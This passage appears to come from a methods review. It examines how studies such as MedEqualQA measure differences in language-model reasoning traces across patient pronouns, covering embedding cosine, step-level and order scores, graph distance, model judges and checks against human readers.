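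These gaps suggest that the vignettes in each pair were not the same. The researchers had deleted one decisive phrase from most prompts, and pairs with different deletions would produce gaps like these. They intended to compare only versions with the same clinical content. But they instructed Llama to keep the markers around the decisive phrases in place, so they probably deleted the phrases after the pronoun edits, separately in each set. If a rewriting program lost or moved a marker, the versions of that question would no longer match across sets.

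This interpretation is based on the printed traces, and there are other explanations. A model can overlook a finding or make one up. The reticulocyte example is the weakest of the three, because the count might have been in GPT-4.1's prompt but left out of its trace. The X-ray example is the strongest, because the trace notes that the result is missing. A rewriting program or the grammar corrector might also have accidentally dropped a phrase, which would produce the same mismatch without a pairing error.

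The similarity scores are evidence against a mix-up throughout the data. All three of these pairs involve the non-binary set. If that whole set were misaligned with the others, comparisons that include it should score lowest, but they score slightly higher than the comparison of original and gender-swapped traces.

Even a few mismatched pairs would matter, because they would concentrate among the lowest scores. The lowest 5% of 23,000 pairs is 1,150 pairs. If 3% of all pairs (690) were mismatched and all of them fell in that group, they would make up 60% of it. The averages would hardly change, but most of the "instability region" would be cases where the model responded sensibly to different symptoms, as a doctor would if only one version of a case mentioned pleural plaques.

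Ghosh and colleagues printed the same three pairs when they published the study in the proceedings of a December 2025 workshop on AI in scientific work. The traces come from items 12427, 19908 and 14743, and the paper refers readers to a public repository for the data. Reading both versions of each vignette would show whether the clinical facts match.

If they do match, the deleted phrases could also help interpret the similarity score. Comparing a complete "he" question with the same question minus its X-ray result would show how far the score falls when a decisive fact is missing. A pronoun edit would be alarming if it lowered the score by nearly as much, but not if it lowered it by a hundredth as much. The study's design calls for all the prompts needed, but the published comparisons are only between pronoun versions.

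### The limitations that the authors acknowledge

Ghosh and colleagues changed only gender, and they note that race, age and income could affect a model's reasoning differently. They also tested only GPT-4.1, whose patterns may not appear in models with another design or other training data. They call for repeating the study on a range of models before drawing general conclusions.

MedEqualQA acknowledges that whole-text similarity gives a broad impression of whether two texts mean the same thing and can miss differences in how a clinical argument runs. The study tried to make up for this by labeling differences by hand. This added useful detail, because a similarity score of 0.73 alone doesn't show whether the tone changed or the decisive fact did.

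Their discussion is less cautious than these caveats. In it, they attribute the low-scoring pairs to "demographic priors", associations with gender that the model absorbed in training, and advise clinicians to examine a model's reasoning as well as its output. The advice is reasonable whether or not pronouns had any effect, since a doctor who read the two traces about the three-year-old would see at once that one of them lacked an X-ray result. The attribution to gender needs evidence that the study did not collect. The workshop abstract by Ghosh and colleagues has the same wording as before about unchanged diagnoses and still doesn't include a count of them.

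## How is the similarity of two reasoning traces measured?

Ghosh and colleagues scored each pair of traces by the cosine similarity of the two traces' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program called an encoder computes from a text. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each encoder produces lists of a fixed length, however long the text is. MiniLM, a small encoder, produces 384 numbers, and BGE-M3, a larger one, produces 1,024.

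Each list gives a direction in space, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The top half multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top half is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

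### Whole-text similarity

Whole-text similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of two complete traces. A study with more than two versions of each patient also needs a way to combine the pairs. *Beyond Accuracy* uses Explanation Demographic Dissonance (EDD), which is one minus the average cosine over all pairs in a set of explanations:

EDD = 1 − mean of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j

Suppose a model explains the same case three times, with "he", "she" and "they", and the three pairs of explanations have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean is 0.8, so the EDD is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The paper computes the score over seven explanations, one for the patient without a demographic description and six for combinations of sex and race, which makes 21 pairs.

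The average doesn't show which explanations differ. If six of the seven explanations have cosines of 0.95 with one another, and the one for Black women has a cosine of 0.60 with each of the rest, the EDD is 0.15. It is also 0.15 if all 21 cosines are 0.85. Only six of the 21 pairs include the version without a demographic description, so most of the score comes from comparing demographic versions with one another.

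*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same subtraction to two opposing justifications. The model justifies its decision about a person, then justifies the opposite decision in the same scenario. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two justifications, so a high score means the explanation changes a lot when the decision does. The paper compares these scores across demographic groups. The method assumes that two opposite arguments have clearly different embeddings.

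The same cosine can mean different things with different encoders. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) scored sentence pairs that human raters had put in the bottom fifth of a similarity scale. Most encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but E5 encoders gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. MedEqualQA's encoder is unnamed, so its average cosine of about 0.85 could be high or unremarkable.

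Encoders also have a maximum text length and typically discard any text beyond it. LaBSE, a widely used multilingual encoder, stops at 256 tokens. Sun and colleagues had many traces of more than 1,000 tokens and found that LaBSE's scores for the truncated texts were uninformative. For whole traces they used BGE-M3 instead, which accepts about 8,000 tokens. Most of the traces printed in the MedEqualQA paper run to about 200 words or more, so with an encoder like LaBSE, the conclusions of many traces might not have affected the score.

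### Differences that embeddings barely register

In an example from Cao, human raters judged the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" nearly equivalent to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", scoring the pair 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet eight of nine encoders put the headline closer to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. With the encoder gte-base, the cosine was 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. In a larger set of sentences, encoders ranked the negation above a close paraphrase about 23% of the time, and above a sentence only roughly similar in meaning 52% of the time.

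*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) attributes this pattern to the way people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes one added or swapped word, while a thorough paraphrase replaces most of the words. In Frias's test material, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full paraphrases about 6%. An embedding that mostly reflects wording will therefore place the reversal closer to the original than the paraphrase.

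Frias also audited a software check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning has changed. It flags a rewrite if the cosine falls below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 altered instructions, and the lowest cosine among them was 0.83. One alteration told staff to "administer" a study drug to participants with chest tightness instead of to "withhold" it, and scored 0.96. The hardest changes to detect were from "must" to "should" and changes in a quantity. In a medical trace, these might be a weakened warning or a wrong dose.

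Some embeddings do contain the information needed to tell a reversal from a paraphrase. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept about as many of the original words, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase closer in 79% to 90% of comparisons, although the encoder in the audited system did no better than chance. But real traces are not matched for word overlap, so the better encoders would still often confuse reversals with paraphrases.

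The problem is probably worse in long texts, because a single "not" is a smaller part of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word sentence about college grants and a second version whose only change is "may very well be" instead of "may be". The cosine between them is 0.96. Negating one of the two raises the cosine to 0.98.

Embeddings can also exaggerate differences. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied correct solutions to math problems. Solutions to the same problem tend to restate the same conditions and use the same setup, whatever the method, and their median word overlap was 61%. On problems with above-median overlap, cosine distance was much worse at distinguishing solutions that used different methods from those that used the same one. Light rewording, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, pushed two solutions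 with the same method further apart than two with different methods. Medical traces about one patient have the same problem, since most begin by repeating the case.

### Matching the traces step by step

Sun and colleagues compare traces in pieces. They instructed the models to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and a program split the text at those headers. If there were no headers, it looked for numbered lists and then for paragraph breaks. It also divided each step into sentences. This way of splitting works less well for text that a model wrote without such instructions. Lee and Hockenmaier note that the format of a trace depends heavily on a model's training data, so splitting at line breaks can produce steps of inconsistent size. Some researchers ask a language model to split the text instead.

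The next task is to put the cosines between sentences on a usable scale. Two unrelated sentences rarely have a cosine of 0, and two sentences with the same meaning rarely reach 1. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate a floor and a ceiling:

calibrated similarity = (cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Rescaling subtracts a floor from each raw cosine and divides the result by the ceiling minus the floor. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The floor is the average cosine between sentences from traces about different questions. The ceiling is the 90th percentile of the cosines between sentences and their own translations, capped at 0.98. With a floor of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.95, a raw cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.77, and one of 0.35 becomes 0.08.

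Translations can't provide a ceiling when both traces are in English, so Sun and colleagues used paraphrased sentences in their English-only comparison. A study of pronouns could do the same, or it could use pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", so that the pronoun itself would not count as a difference in reasoning.

To compare two steps, the method finds the most similar sentence in the other step for each sentence, averages these scores in each direction, and combines the two averages. It then repeats the procedure one level up. Let A(i, j) be the similarity between step i of the first trace and step j of the second:

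P = average over i of the highest A(i, j) in row i

R = average over j of the highest A(i, j) in column j

S = 2PR / (P + R)

P measures how much of the first trace has a counterpart in the second, and R measures the reverse. S, the step-level similarity, is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. Using both directions matters when one trace leaves out a step. Suppose the "he" trace about the shipyard worker has three steps, on the X-ray, the shipyard and the cigarettes, and the "she" trace has only the X-ray and the cigarettes. If matching steps score 1 and all others 0, R is 1 because both steps in the "she" trace have counterparts, P is 2/3 because the shipyard step has none, and S is 0.8.

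The same omission lowers S less in a longer trace. If the "he" trace had twelve steps and the "she" trace had only eleven of them, S would be 0.96. With a score that high, an omitted contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) could easily go unnoticed.

### The order of the steps

Now suppose that both traces contain all three steps in identical words, but the "he" trace mentions the shipyard before the cigarettes and the "she" trace the other way round. These are the similarities between their steps:

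| | "She" 1: X-ray | "She" 2: cigarettes | "She" 3: shipyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"He" 1: X-ray** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **"He" 2: shipyard** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **"He" 3: cigarettes** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row and every column contains a 1, so P, R and S are all 1. Order consistency has to be a separate score. Sun and colleagues base theirs on Kendall's tau (τ), a standard measure of how well two rankings agree:

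τ = (pairs of steps in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The X-ray comes before both the shipyard and the cigarettes in each trace, but the order of the shipyard and the cigarettes is reversed. Two of the three pairs agree and one doesn't, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or one third. The score ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same order. It is coarse for short traces, since two traces with the same three steps can only score 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1.

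Steps in real traces don't match so cleanly, so Sun and colleagues spread each step's match over several candidates. They cube the similarities to favor stronger matches, then divide each row by its total. A step with a similarity of 1 to its counterpart and 0.4 to the other two steps then gives its counterpart about 89% of the weight. Each pair of steps counts as partly in the same order, partly reversed and partly tied, and the final score averages both directions. If every 0 in the table were 0.4, S would still be 1, but τ would be 0.29 instead of 0.33. Ties also lower τ, so a trace that merges several steps into one can get a low τ even though nothing is out of order.

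A whole-text score for the two shipyard traces would probably be close to 1, since they consist of the same sentences. Sun and colleagues tested a more extreme case with a five-step English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop. They paired it with a Chinese translation and then made deliberate changes to the translation:

| Chinese version | Whole-text similarity | Step-level similarity | Order consistency |
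|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.851 | 0.827 | 0.960 |
| Steps in reverse order | 0.834 | 0.857 | −0.964 |
| One step left out | 0.848 | 0.746 | 0.884 |
| Specific dates replaced by general claims | 0.779 | 0.366 | 0.643 |
| Unrelated topic, same final answer | 0.346 | 0.035 | 0.495 |

Reversing the whole argument lowered whole-text similarity by only 0.017, and leaving out a step lowered it by 0.003. The step-level and order scores detected the changes they were designed for. But even the direct translation had a step-level similarity of 0.827, so a score below 1 doesn't always mean the content differs. The unrelated trace had an order consistency of 0.495 because the formula compares the positions of even weak matches. An order score therefore means little when step-level similarity is low. These are all variations on a single example, so the exact numbers matter less than the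 pattern.

The measures often give different results on real traces too. The English and Spanish answers about wearing sandals in snow had a whole-text similarity of 0.875, a step-level similarity of 0.338 and an order consistency of 0.009. Sun and colleagues compared whole-text and step-level similarity in 18 combinations of model and benchmark. In each one, between 52% and 67% of the trace pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity were not in the top quarter for step-level similarity. If the two rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 75%.

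Step-level similarity still depends on cosines between sentences, so it can miss a negation or a changed dose. It also gives every step equal weight. Suppose the shipyard and the cigarettes appear in both traces, but the most important factor is asbestos in the "he" trace and smoking in the "she" trace. Only a few words differ, and both scores might be close to 1. This was among the most common kinds of difference in the pairs that Ghosh and colleagues labeled by hand.

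The score also depends on the encoder. When Sun and colleagues replaced LaBSE with a version of MiniLM, average step-level similarity on three benchmarks rose by about 0.08, although the traces had not changed. They recommend comparing ranks within one encoder and giving little weight to absolute values.

### Comparing the structure of the argument

Another approach represents each trace as a graph whose points are facts and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (Revalor, Rehman and Pal, 2026) uses graphs to measure how much a model's reasoning varies when it answers the same question 20 times. The model has to state which earlier steps each step depends on. A second model, GPT-4o, breaks the steps into simple facts with a subject, a verb and an object, while keeping the dependencies. An encoder then produces an embedding for each fact.

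The comparison uses graph edit distance, the cost of turning one graph into the other by adding, deleting and replacing facts and arrows. Replacing one fact with another costs one minus the cosine between them, so swapping a fact for a paraphrase is cheap. Revalor and colleagues divide the total cost by the average number of facts in the two graphs. If g is the result and C is the cosine between the two conclusions, the similarity is:

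similarity = 0.4 × C + 0.6 × exp(−5g²)

The distance is one minus this similarity. For two traces with identical conclusions and g = 0.2, the similarity is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.82, or 0.89, and the distance is 0.11. The conclusion term makes sense for detecting unreliable answers, but it is unhelpful for studying different reasons for the same answer, because the distance between traces with identical conclusions cannot exceed 0.6, however different the arguments are.

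The graph helps distinguish a change in logic from a change in presentation. In the example with the swapped steps, the shipyard and the cigarettes both support the CT scan and neither depends on the other, so the two graphs would be identical, with a distance of 0. That is reasonable if order is only a matter of style, but not if it signals priority, as in a list of possible diagnoses. The graph's arrows also have no weights, so it does not directly show which fact was decisive. And because the penalty for replacing a fact depends on cosine similarity, "the X-ray shows pleural plaques" and "the X-ray shows no pleural plaques" may count as nearly the same fact.

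The dependencies also come from the model's own description of its argument, which may be wrong. Lee and Hockenmaier add that an older type of graph comparison, which checks a trace against a known solution, may not work for tasks without an obvious graph form, such as commonsense questions. Diagnosis is probably often such a task, since a doctor weighs several findings together instead of deriving each from the last.

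### Asking another language model

A researcher can also ask a language model whether both traces contain the same reasoning. A good model judge can detect a negation or a missing contraindication because it processes the sentences themselves rather than a cosine similarity score. It can also follow instructions about which differences to ignore.

Those instructions strongly affect the result. The prompt in *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), a study of variety in problem-solving, tells the judge to ignore minor differences in wording or calculation and focus on the core approach. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) asks its judge a similar question, but the judge must also answer "different" when two responses share a general approach and differ in a crucial intermediate step. The two shipyard traces might count as the same under the first prompt, since both argue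 that a new shadow in a high-risk patient calls for a scan, but they would probably count as different under the second.

Some judges sort traces into groups instead of comparing two at a time. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 all the correct solutions to a math problem and had it group them by approach, defined by the mathematical tools, the way the problem is set up and the perspective taken. The same method could work for traces about patients. A researcher could collect 20 "he" traces and 20 "she" traces, hide the pronouns in case the judge is biased, have the judge group the traces by main argument, and count how many of each kind fall into each group.

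Language models used as judges can also miss large differences. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 the same instructions as their annotators, and it rated two traces as the same reasoning even though one eliminated every wrong option and the other went directly to the right answer.

A judge can also look for a specific fault instead of rating similarity. *Beyond Accuracy* had GPT-4o mini compare two explanations for the same patient, one generated with the patient's race and sex stated and one without. The judge then decided, yes or no, whether the first contained unsupported assumptions about the patient's group. This can catch a stereotype that barely changes the cosine similarity. It would probably miss an explanation that omits a woman's years at the shipyard, because the omission involves no stereotype. No clinician checked the judge's answers.

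### Sorting differences by hand

People can read the pairs and assign each difference to a category. This is the only method here that relies on a reader's understanding of the subject. A clinician, for example, could tell whether a missing sentence mattered. It is also slow, and Ghosh and colleagues labeled only 600 of their 69,000 pairs.

Labels can capture only the differences that their categories cover. None of MedEqualQA's four categories fits a pair of traces that contradict each other about whether the patient has pleural plaques, or that recommend different doses of the same drug. A labeler would have to put such a pair in the nearest category or leave it out. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by including an "other" tag with a written description.

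Instructions also affect human ratings. Sun and colleagues told annotators who were torn between two ratings to choose the one that meant a greater difference. This makes the ratings more consistent but shifts them toward finding differences. Annotators were also told to judge whether the reasoning was the same, not whether it was correct.

Comparing two traces with each other cannot reveal an omission they share. For example, a patient's failing kidneys can make the contrast dye used in some CT scans dangerous. If neither trace mentions the kidneys, the two may be identical and both inadequate. Finding such an omission requires comparing each trace with the case itself.

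None of these measures needs the model's probabilities, unlike Jensen-Shannon divergence, but all of them need the text of the trace.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text similarity | Embeddings of two complete traces | Negations, omitted steps, changed order | An encoder that accepts the full length |
| Explanation Demographic Dissonance | Average of all whole-text cosines in a set | The same, and which version stands out | The same, with one trace for each version |
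| Step-level similarity | Each step with its best match, in both directions | Negations, changed emphasis, order | Traces that divide into steps, an encoder, sample sentences for the floor and ceiling |
| Order consistency | The sequence of matched steps | Differences in content | The same as step-level similarity |
| Graph distance | Facts and the dependencies between them | Negations, emphasis, order of presentation | Stated dependencies, a model to extract facts, an encoder |
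| Judgment by a language model | Whatever the prompt specifies | Differences that the prompt excludes or the judge plays down | A capable model and a careful prompt |
| Hand coding | Differences on a fixed list | Differences without a category | Readers who know the subject, and time |

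## How do we know that a similarity score tracks real differences in reasoning?

An encoder will produce a cosine for any two texts, so a score of 0.85 is weak evidence about reasoning until someone has checked what makes the score rise and fall. The most direct check is to have people compare pairs of traces without seeing the scores, and then check whether the pairs they judged alike also scored high. Researchers can also damage a trace, by deleting a step or reversing the argument, and see whether the score drops. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, call agreement with expert readers "soundness" and sensitivity to damage "goodness."

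A similarity score should also hardly change when someone rewords a trace but keeps every step. Otherwise, a study will report differences in phrasing as differences in reasoning. Using a different encoder should not change the study's conclusion either, because researchers often choose an encoder for convenience.

Measures that look sensible can fail these checks. Nandi and colleagues damaged reasoning traces about 8,600 factual claims to varying degrees and tested whether existing measures of trace quality changed with the damage. They used Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the score and the damage are unrelated. ROSCOE, a suite of step-by-step scores whose method of aligning steps Sun and colleagues partly reuse, averaged only 0.06 to 0.10. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.21 on logic puzzles and about −0.03 on school math. Agreement between a language model judge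 and the human ratings did not exceed 0.08 on any of four benchmarks. These measures grade one trace instead of comparing two, so the figures don't carry over to similarity scores. But they are a reason not to assume that a measure that works on puzzles will also work on patient cases.

### A test on traces that share a correct answer

Sun and colleagues have done the most to check a score that compares traces. They put the same questions to six models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 235B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, which gives 21 language pairs. Each model received 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), SciBench (science problems with numerical answers) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need everyday knowledge).

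The researchers compared two traces only if both reached the correct answer. A language model also checked every trace with a correct answer, and if it found one invalid, the researchers dropped that question for all languages. This left between 268 and 451 questions for each combination of model and benchmark, and about 115,000 pairs of traces overall. Any difference within a pair is therefore in the reasoning behind the same answer.

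The table gives the range of averages across the six models. The last column shows what share of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity are not in the top quarter for step-level similarity.

| Benchmark | Whole-text similarity | Step-level similarity | Order consistency | Top quarter on whole text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | 0.787–0.800 | 0.513–0.569 | 0.348–0.469 | 53.9–66.0% |
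| SciBench | 0.770–0.796 | 0.502–0.629 | 0.321–0.470 | 61.5–67.3% |
| StrategyQA | 0.793–0.857 | 0.515–0.598 | 0.307–0.418 | 52.1–60.2% |

The first two columns use different scales. Whole-text similarity is a raw cosine from one encoder, and step-level similarity is a rescaled score from another, so the columns don't show that traces look 80% alike but are really 55% alike. Sun and colleagues make the same point and base their conclusion on ranks.

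Whole-text and step-level similarity scores are only loosely related. Among 100 pairs of traces, 13 to 17 of the 25 with the highest whole-text similarity would not be among the 25 with the highest step-level similarity. If the scores were unrelated, that number would be about 19. On average, three of the 25 would be in the bottom quarter for step-level similarity, compared with six if the scores were unrelated.

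Two scores can disagree because either one is wrong or because both are noisy, so the comparison alone does not show that whole-text similarity is the worse of the two.

### Comparing the scores with human readers

To find out which score was closer to a reader's judgment, Sun and colleagues had bilingual volunteers compare 60 English–Chinese pairs and 60 English–Spanish pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the pairs, and all had correct answers. Four annotators worked on each language pair, and at least two rated every item as "same", "partially different" or "substantially different" without seeing the scores.

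The researchers drew items from every combination of low, middle and high scores on the two measures. If they had chosen only pairs with high whole-text similarity, that score would hardly have varied and could not have correlated with anything.

| | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of readers' ratings with step-level similarity | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with order consistency | 0.42 | 0.38 |
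| Correlation with whole-text similarity | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Agreement among annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Whole-text similarity had no detectable relation to the readers' ratings, which were coded from 0 (substantially different) to 2 (same). English–Spanish pairs in the lowest third for whole-text similarity averaged 1.31, and those in the highest third averaged 1.30. For step-level similarity, the averages were 0.92 and 1.65. In both studies, the correlation with readers' ratings was about 0.4 higher for step-level similarity than for whole-text similarity, a gap that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007 in each).

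This is a small study, though, and the correlation for step-level similarity is modest. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings (0.44² ≈ 0.19), partly because the annotators disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance, and Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from ratings with an alpha below 0.667. Averaging several annotators' ratings makes them more reliable. When Sun and colleagues corrected for the remaining noise, the two correlations rose to 0.47 and 0.49, so step-level similarity would still miss much of what readers see even if the ratings were perfect.

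The annotation guide may also have favored the step-level score, because merging steps counts as a partial difference under the guide and also lowers the score. The researchers included a yes-or-no question about whether a difference would change a reviewer's conclusion, which is closer to what a doctor would care about, but they report no results for it. The traces come from one model, and the two traces in every pair are in different languages, unlike a pair of "he" and "she" traces in English.

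Sun and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the annotators' instructions and had it rate the English–Chinese pairs. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.235 with the human ratings, which is not statistically significant, while step-level similarity had a correlation of 0.419 with them on the same items. GPT-5.6 never used the label "substantially different". Counting it as a fifth annotator lowered Krippendorff's alpha from 0.46 to 0.24.

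GPT-5.6 was within one category of the human majority on 96% of items, but this is an easy standard to meet on a three-point scale, since a rating of "partially different" is always within one category of the majority. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is also too small to prove that the step-level score beats the judge. They say it covers all 60 pairs, but the percentages and p-values fit 45 pairs, which may be a first batch.

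### Damage, rewording and other encoders

Sun and colleagues deliberately altered a single example, the trace about Aristotle and the laptop. Removing a step lowered the step-level similarity from 0.827 to 0.746. Merging some of the steps instead lowered it to 0.723, and dividing the same content unevenly lowered it to 0.631, so both changes reduced the score more than removing a step did. A study that relied on this score could mistake a model's habit of writing longer steps for missing content.

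This weakness does not explain the main result. Among pairs with equal numbers of steps, 49.5% to 71.0% of those in the top quarter for whole-text similarity were still outside the top quarter for step-level similarity.

The annotators' labels also suggest that step-level similarity reflects more than wording. In the English–Spanish study, annotators marked a wording difference on about a fifth of the pairs, whether similarity was low, middling or high. They marked missing content, uneven level of detail and changed order three to four times as often at low scores as at high ones.

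*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how rewording affects whole-text cosine. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 300 solutions to competition math problems, with instructions to keep every step and change only the language and notation. The rewritten solutions had an average cosine of 0.834 with their originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. The researchers conclude that rewording moves a solution only marginally. A less generous reading is that rewording alone produces about half the distance (one minus cosine) between two separate solutions, 0.166 out of 0.319.

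A rewording test also works only if the rewording does not change the reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrased traces from each of three subjects with their originals. It judged 98% equivalent in science, 93% in math and 92% in logic, where paraphrasing sometimes lost a fine point of the argument. Some of the drop from 1 to 0.834 may therefore come from real changes in reasoning, although Zhou and colleagues do not report checking for this.

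The ranking result of Sun and colleagues largely held when they changed the encoder. They recalculated step-level similarity for Claude Opus 4.6 with two other encoders, BGE-M3 and MiniLM, and the mismatch in the top quarter stayed between 50.1% and 65.5%. The ranks of individual questions were less stable. The correlation between a question's rank under the original encoder and under a replacement ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, depending on the benchmark and encoder.

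All of these swaps changed the step-level score. The whole-text score always came from BGE-M3, so the human study shows only that this one encoder's whole-text cosine did not follow readers' judgments. A better encoder's score might, but nobody has repeated the comparison with one.

### Two studies in which cosine worked

Tajik, Simon and colleagues (2026) found in *Disagreement as Data* that the cosine similarity between two AI agents' reasoning traces tracks whether the agents agree. Both agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-32B but were assigned different personalities, such as bold and empathetic. They labeled segments of online math tutoring sessions as greetings, encouragement, instruction and so on. For each of 9,746 pairs of responses, the researchers calculated the cosine between the two reasoning traces and recorded whether the labels matched.

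The correlation between the two was 0.54. Traces with matching labels had an average cosine of 0.957, and those with different labels averaged 0.904, a gap of more than one standard deviation. The pattern held at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the encoder, BERT, processed only the first 512 tokens of each trace.

The score is checked here against whether the agents chose the same label, which is a kind of answer agreement. No one judged whether the reasoning was the same across all the pairs. Two human coders did read 120 pairs in which the labels matched and the cosine was fairly low, between 0.55 and 0.78, and they found varied justifications. For the label "guiding feedback", one agent might stress that the tutor was confirming an answer and another that the tutor was correcting one. Some of the variety was only in presentation, as when one agent went through every label in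 the codebook and the other went straight to its choice. The coders did not read a comparison set of pairs with the same label and a high cosine, so we don't know whether those justifications varied less. Ghosh and colleagues left the same gap by labeling only low-scoring pairs.

Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they compared cosine similarity with judgments about reasoning. Their training method rewards a model for solutions with low cosine similarity to one another, so they needed to know that it was not rewarding new phrasing. A small model wrote 64 solutions to each of 60 competition problems. For each problem, they sampled pairs from the most similar and least similar thirds, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether the two solutions in each pair used the same mathematical approach.

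The judge called 77.2% of the high-similarity pairs the same and 90.6% of the low-similarity pairs different. This is good agreement, although leaving out the middle third makes the task easier. The judge still found different approaches in nearly a quarter of the pairs with the highest cosine similarity.

Agreement was weakest on short solutions, at 75% on problems where solutions ran under 3,000 tokens, compared with 92% where they ran over 6,000. The medical traces in MedEqualQA, many of them a few hundred words long, are at the short end of that range, where agreement was lowest.

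### Whether the findings conflict

Sun and colleagues found that whole-text cosine similarity had no relation to human judgments, while the other two studies found a clear relation to label agreement and to a model's judgments. These findings are compatible if cosine similarity distinguishes traces that reach different answers but not traces that reach the same answer by different reasoning. No study has run the two comparisons side by side, so this is an inference, but several results point toward it.

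Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of solutions that could have different answers, and most pairs probably did not share a correct one. The model solved 19% of one year's competition problems and 16% of the next year's. Even if it solved some problems every time and the rest never, fewer than one random pair in five would consist of two correct solutions. In their worked example, six of eight solutions to one problem answered 19 and formed a tight cluster, while the other two, which answered 31 and 7221, were set apart. They present this as cosine similarity capturing the logic of the solutions, but an encoder that responded mainly to the numbers in the text could produce the same cluster.

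A separate analysis covered only pairs in which both solutions were correct. Another judge, Qwen3-235B, found different approaches in only 11% of these pairs before training and 22% after it. The two analyses used different judges and training data, and there were at most 51 pairs at each stage. Still, the 90.6% figure for low-similarity pairs would be easier to explain if many of those pairs had different answers.

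Sun and colleagues supply a more direct comparison. For English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs, they also scored the traces that they had excluded for wrong answers:

| Outcome | Pairs | Median whole-text similarity | Median step-level similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 11,176 | 0.837 | 0.570 |
| Same wrong answer | 225 | 0.834 | 0.511 |
| Different wrong answers | 137 | 0.816 | 0.528 |
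| One correct, one wrong | 1,318 | 0.814 | 0.512 |

Whole-text similarity is lower in the two rows where the answers differ than in the two rows where they match, which have nearly identical scores. The gap between differing and matching answers is small. A pair with two correct answers scores higher than a pair with one correct answer about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation.

Step-level similarity is lower between traces that share a wrong answer than between traces that share a correct one, but mostly because shared mistakes occur on hard questions, where correct traces also vary more. Among questions that equal numbers of languages had answered correctly, most of the gap disappeared, and the rest could have been due to chance. A low step-level score therefore indicates a hard question more than a wrong answer.

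A similarity score may detect different answers more easily than different reasoning. Traces that reach different answers usually contain different numbers, options or diagnoses, which changes many of the words. When the answers match, the traces share those words and may differ only in an omitted fact or a change in emphasis, which hardly changes a whole-text embedding. Lee and colleagues studied only correct math solutions and found that cosine similarity was much worse at telling methods apart when the solutions shared more of their wording, which fits this explanation.

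The studies differ in other ways that might explain the results instead. Sun and colleagues compared texts in different languages, using human readers and the BGE-M3 encoder. Zhou and colleagues compared English math solutions, using a model as judge and a larger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

The choice of encoder might matter a good deal. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) tested two encoders on 45 traces, five for each of nine questions. Human annotators had confirmed that the five traces for each question were similar in meaning. The test used each trace to search for the others on the same question. BGE-M3 placed 22.2% of the matching traces in its top ten results, and a small Qwen3 encoder placed 13.3%. If the search covered the other 44 traces, ten random results would include about 23% of the matches. These traces came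 from a multi-agent system and may share a lot of standard text, but BGE-M3 did no better than chance on them.

### Which demographic studies checked their measure

Changing a pronoun usually doesn't change the model's answer. A study of "same answer, different reasoning" therefore uses cosine similarity on pairs of responses with the same answer, where the evidence that it tracks differences in reasoning is weakest. Neither MedEqualQA nor *Beyond Accuracy* compared its similarity scores with human readers' judgments.

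Ghosh and colleagues read 600 pairs, but all had nearly the same low similarity score, so the labels could not show whether readers find fewer differences as the score rises.

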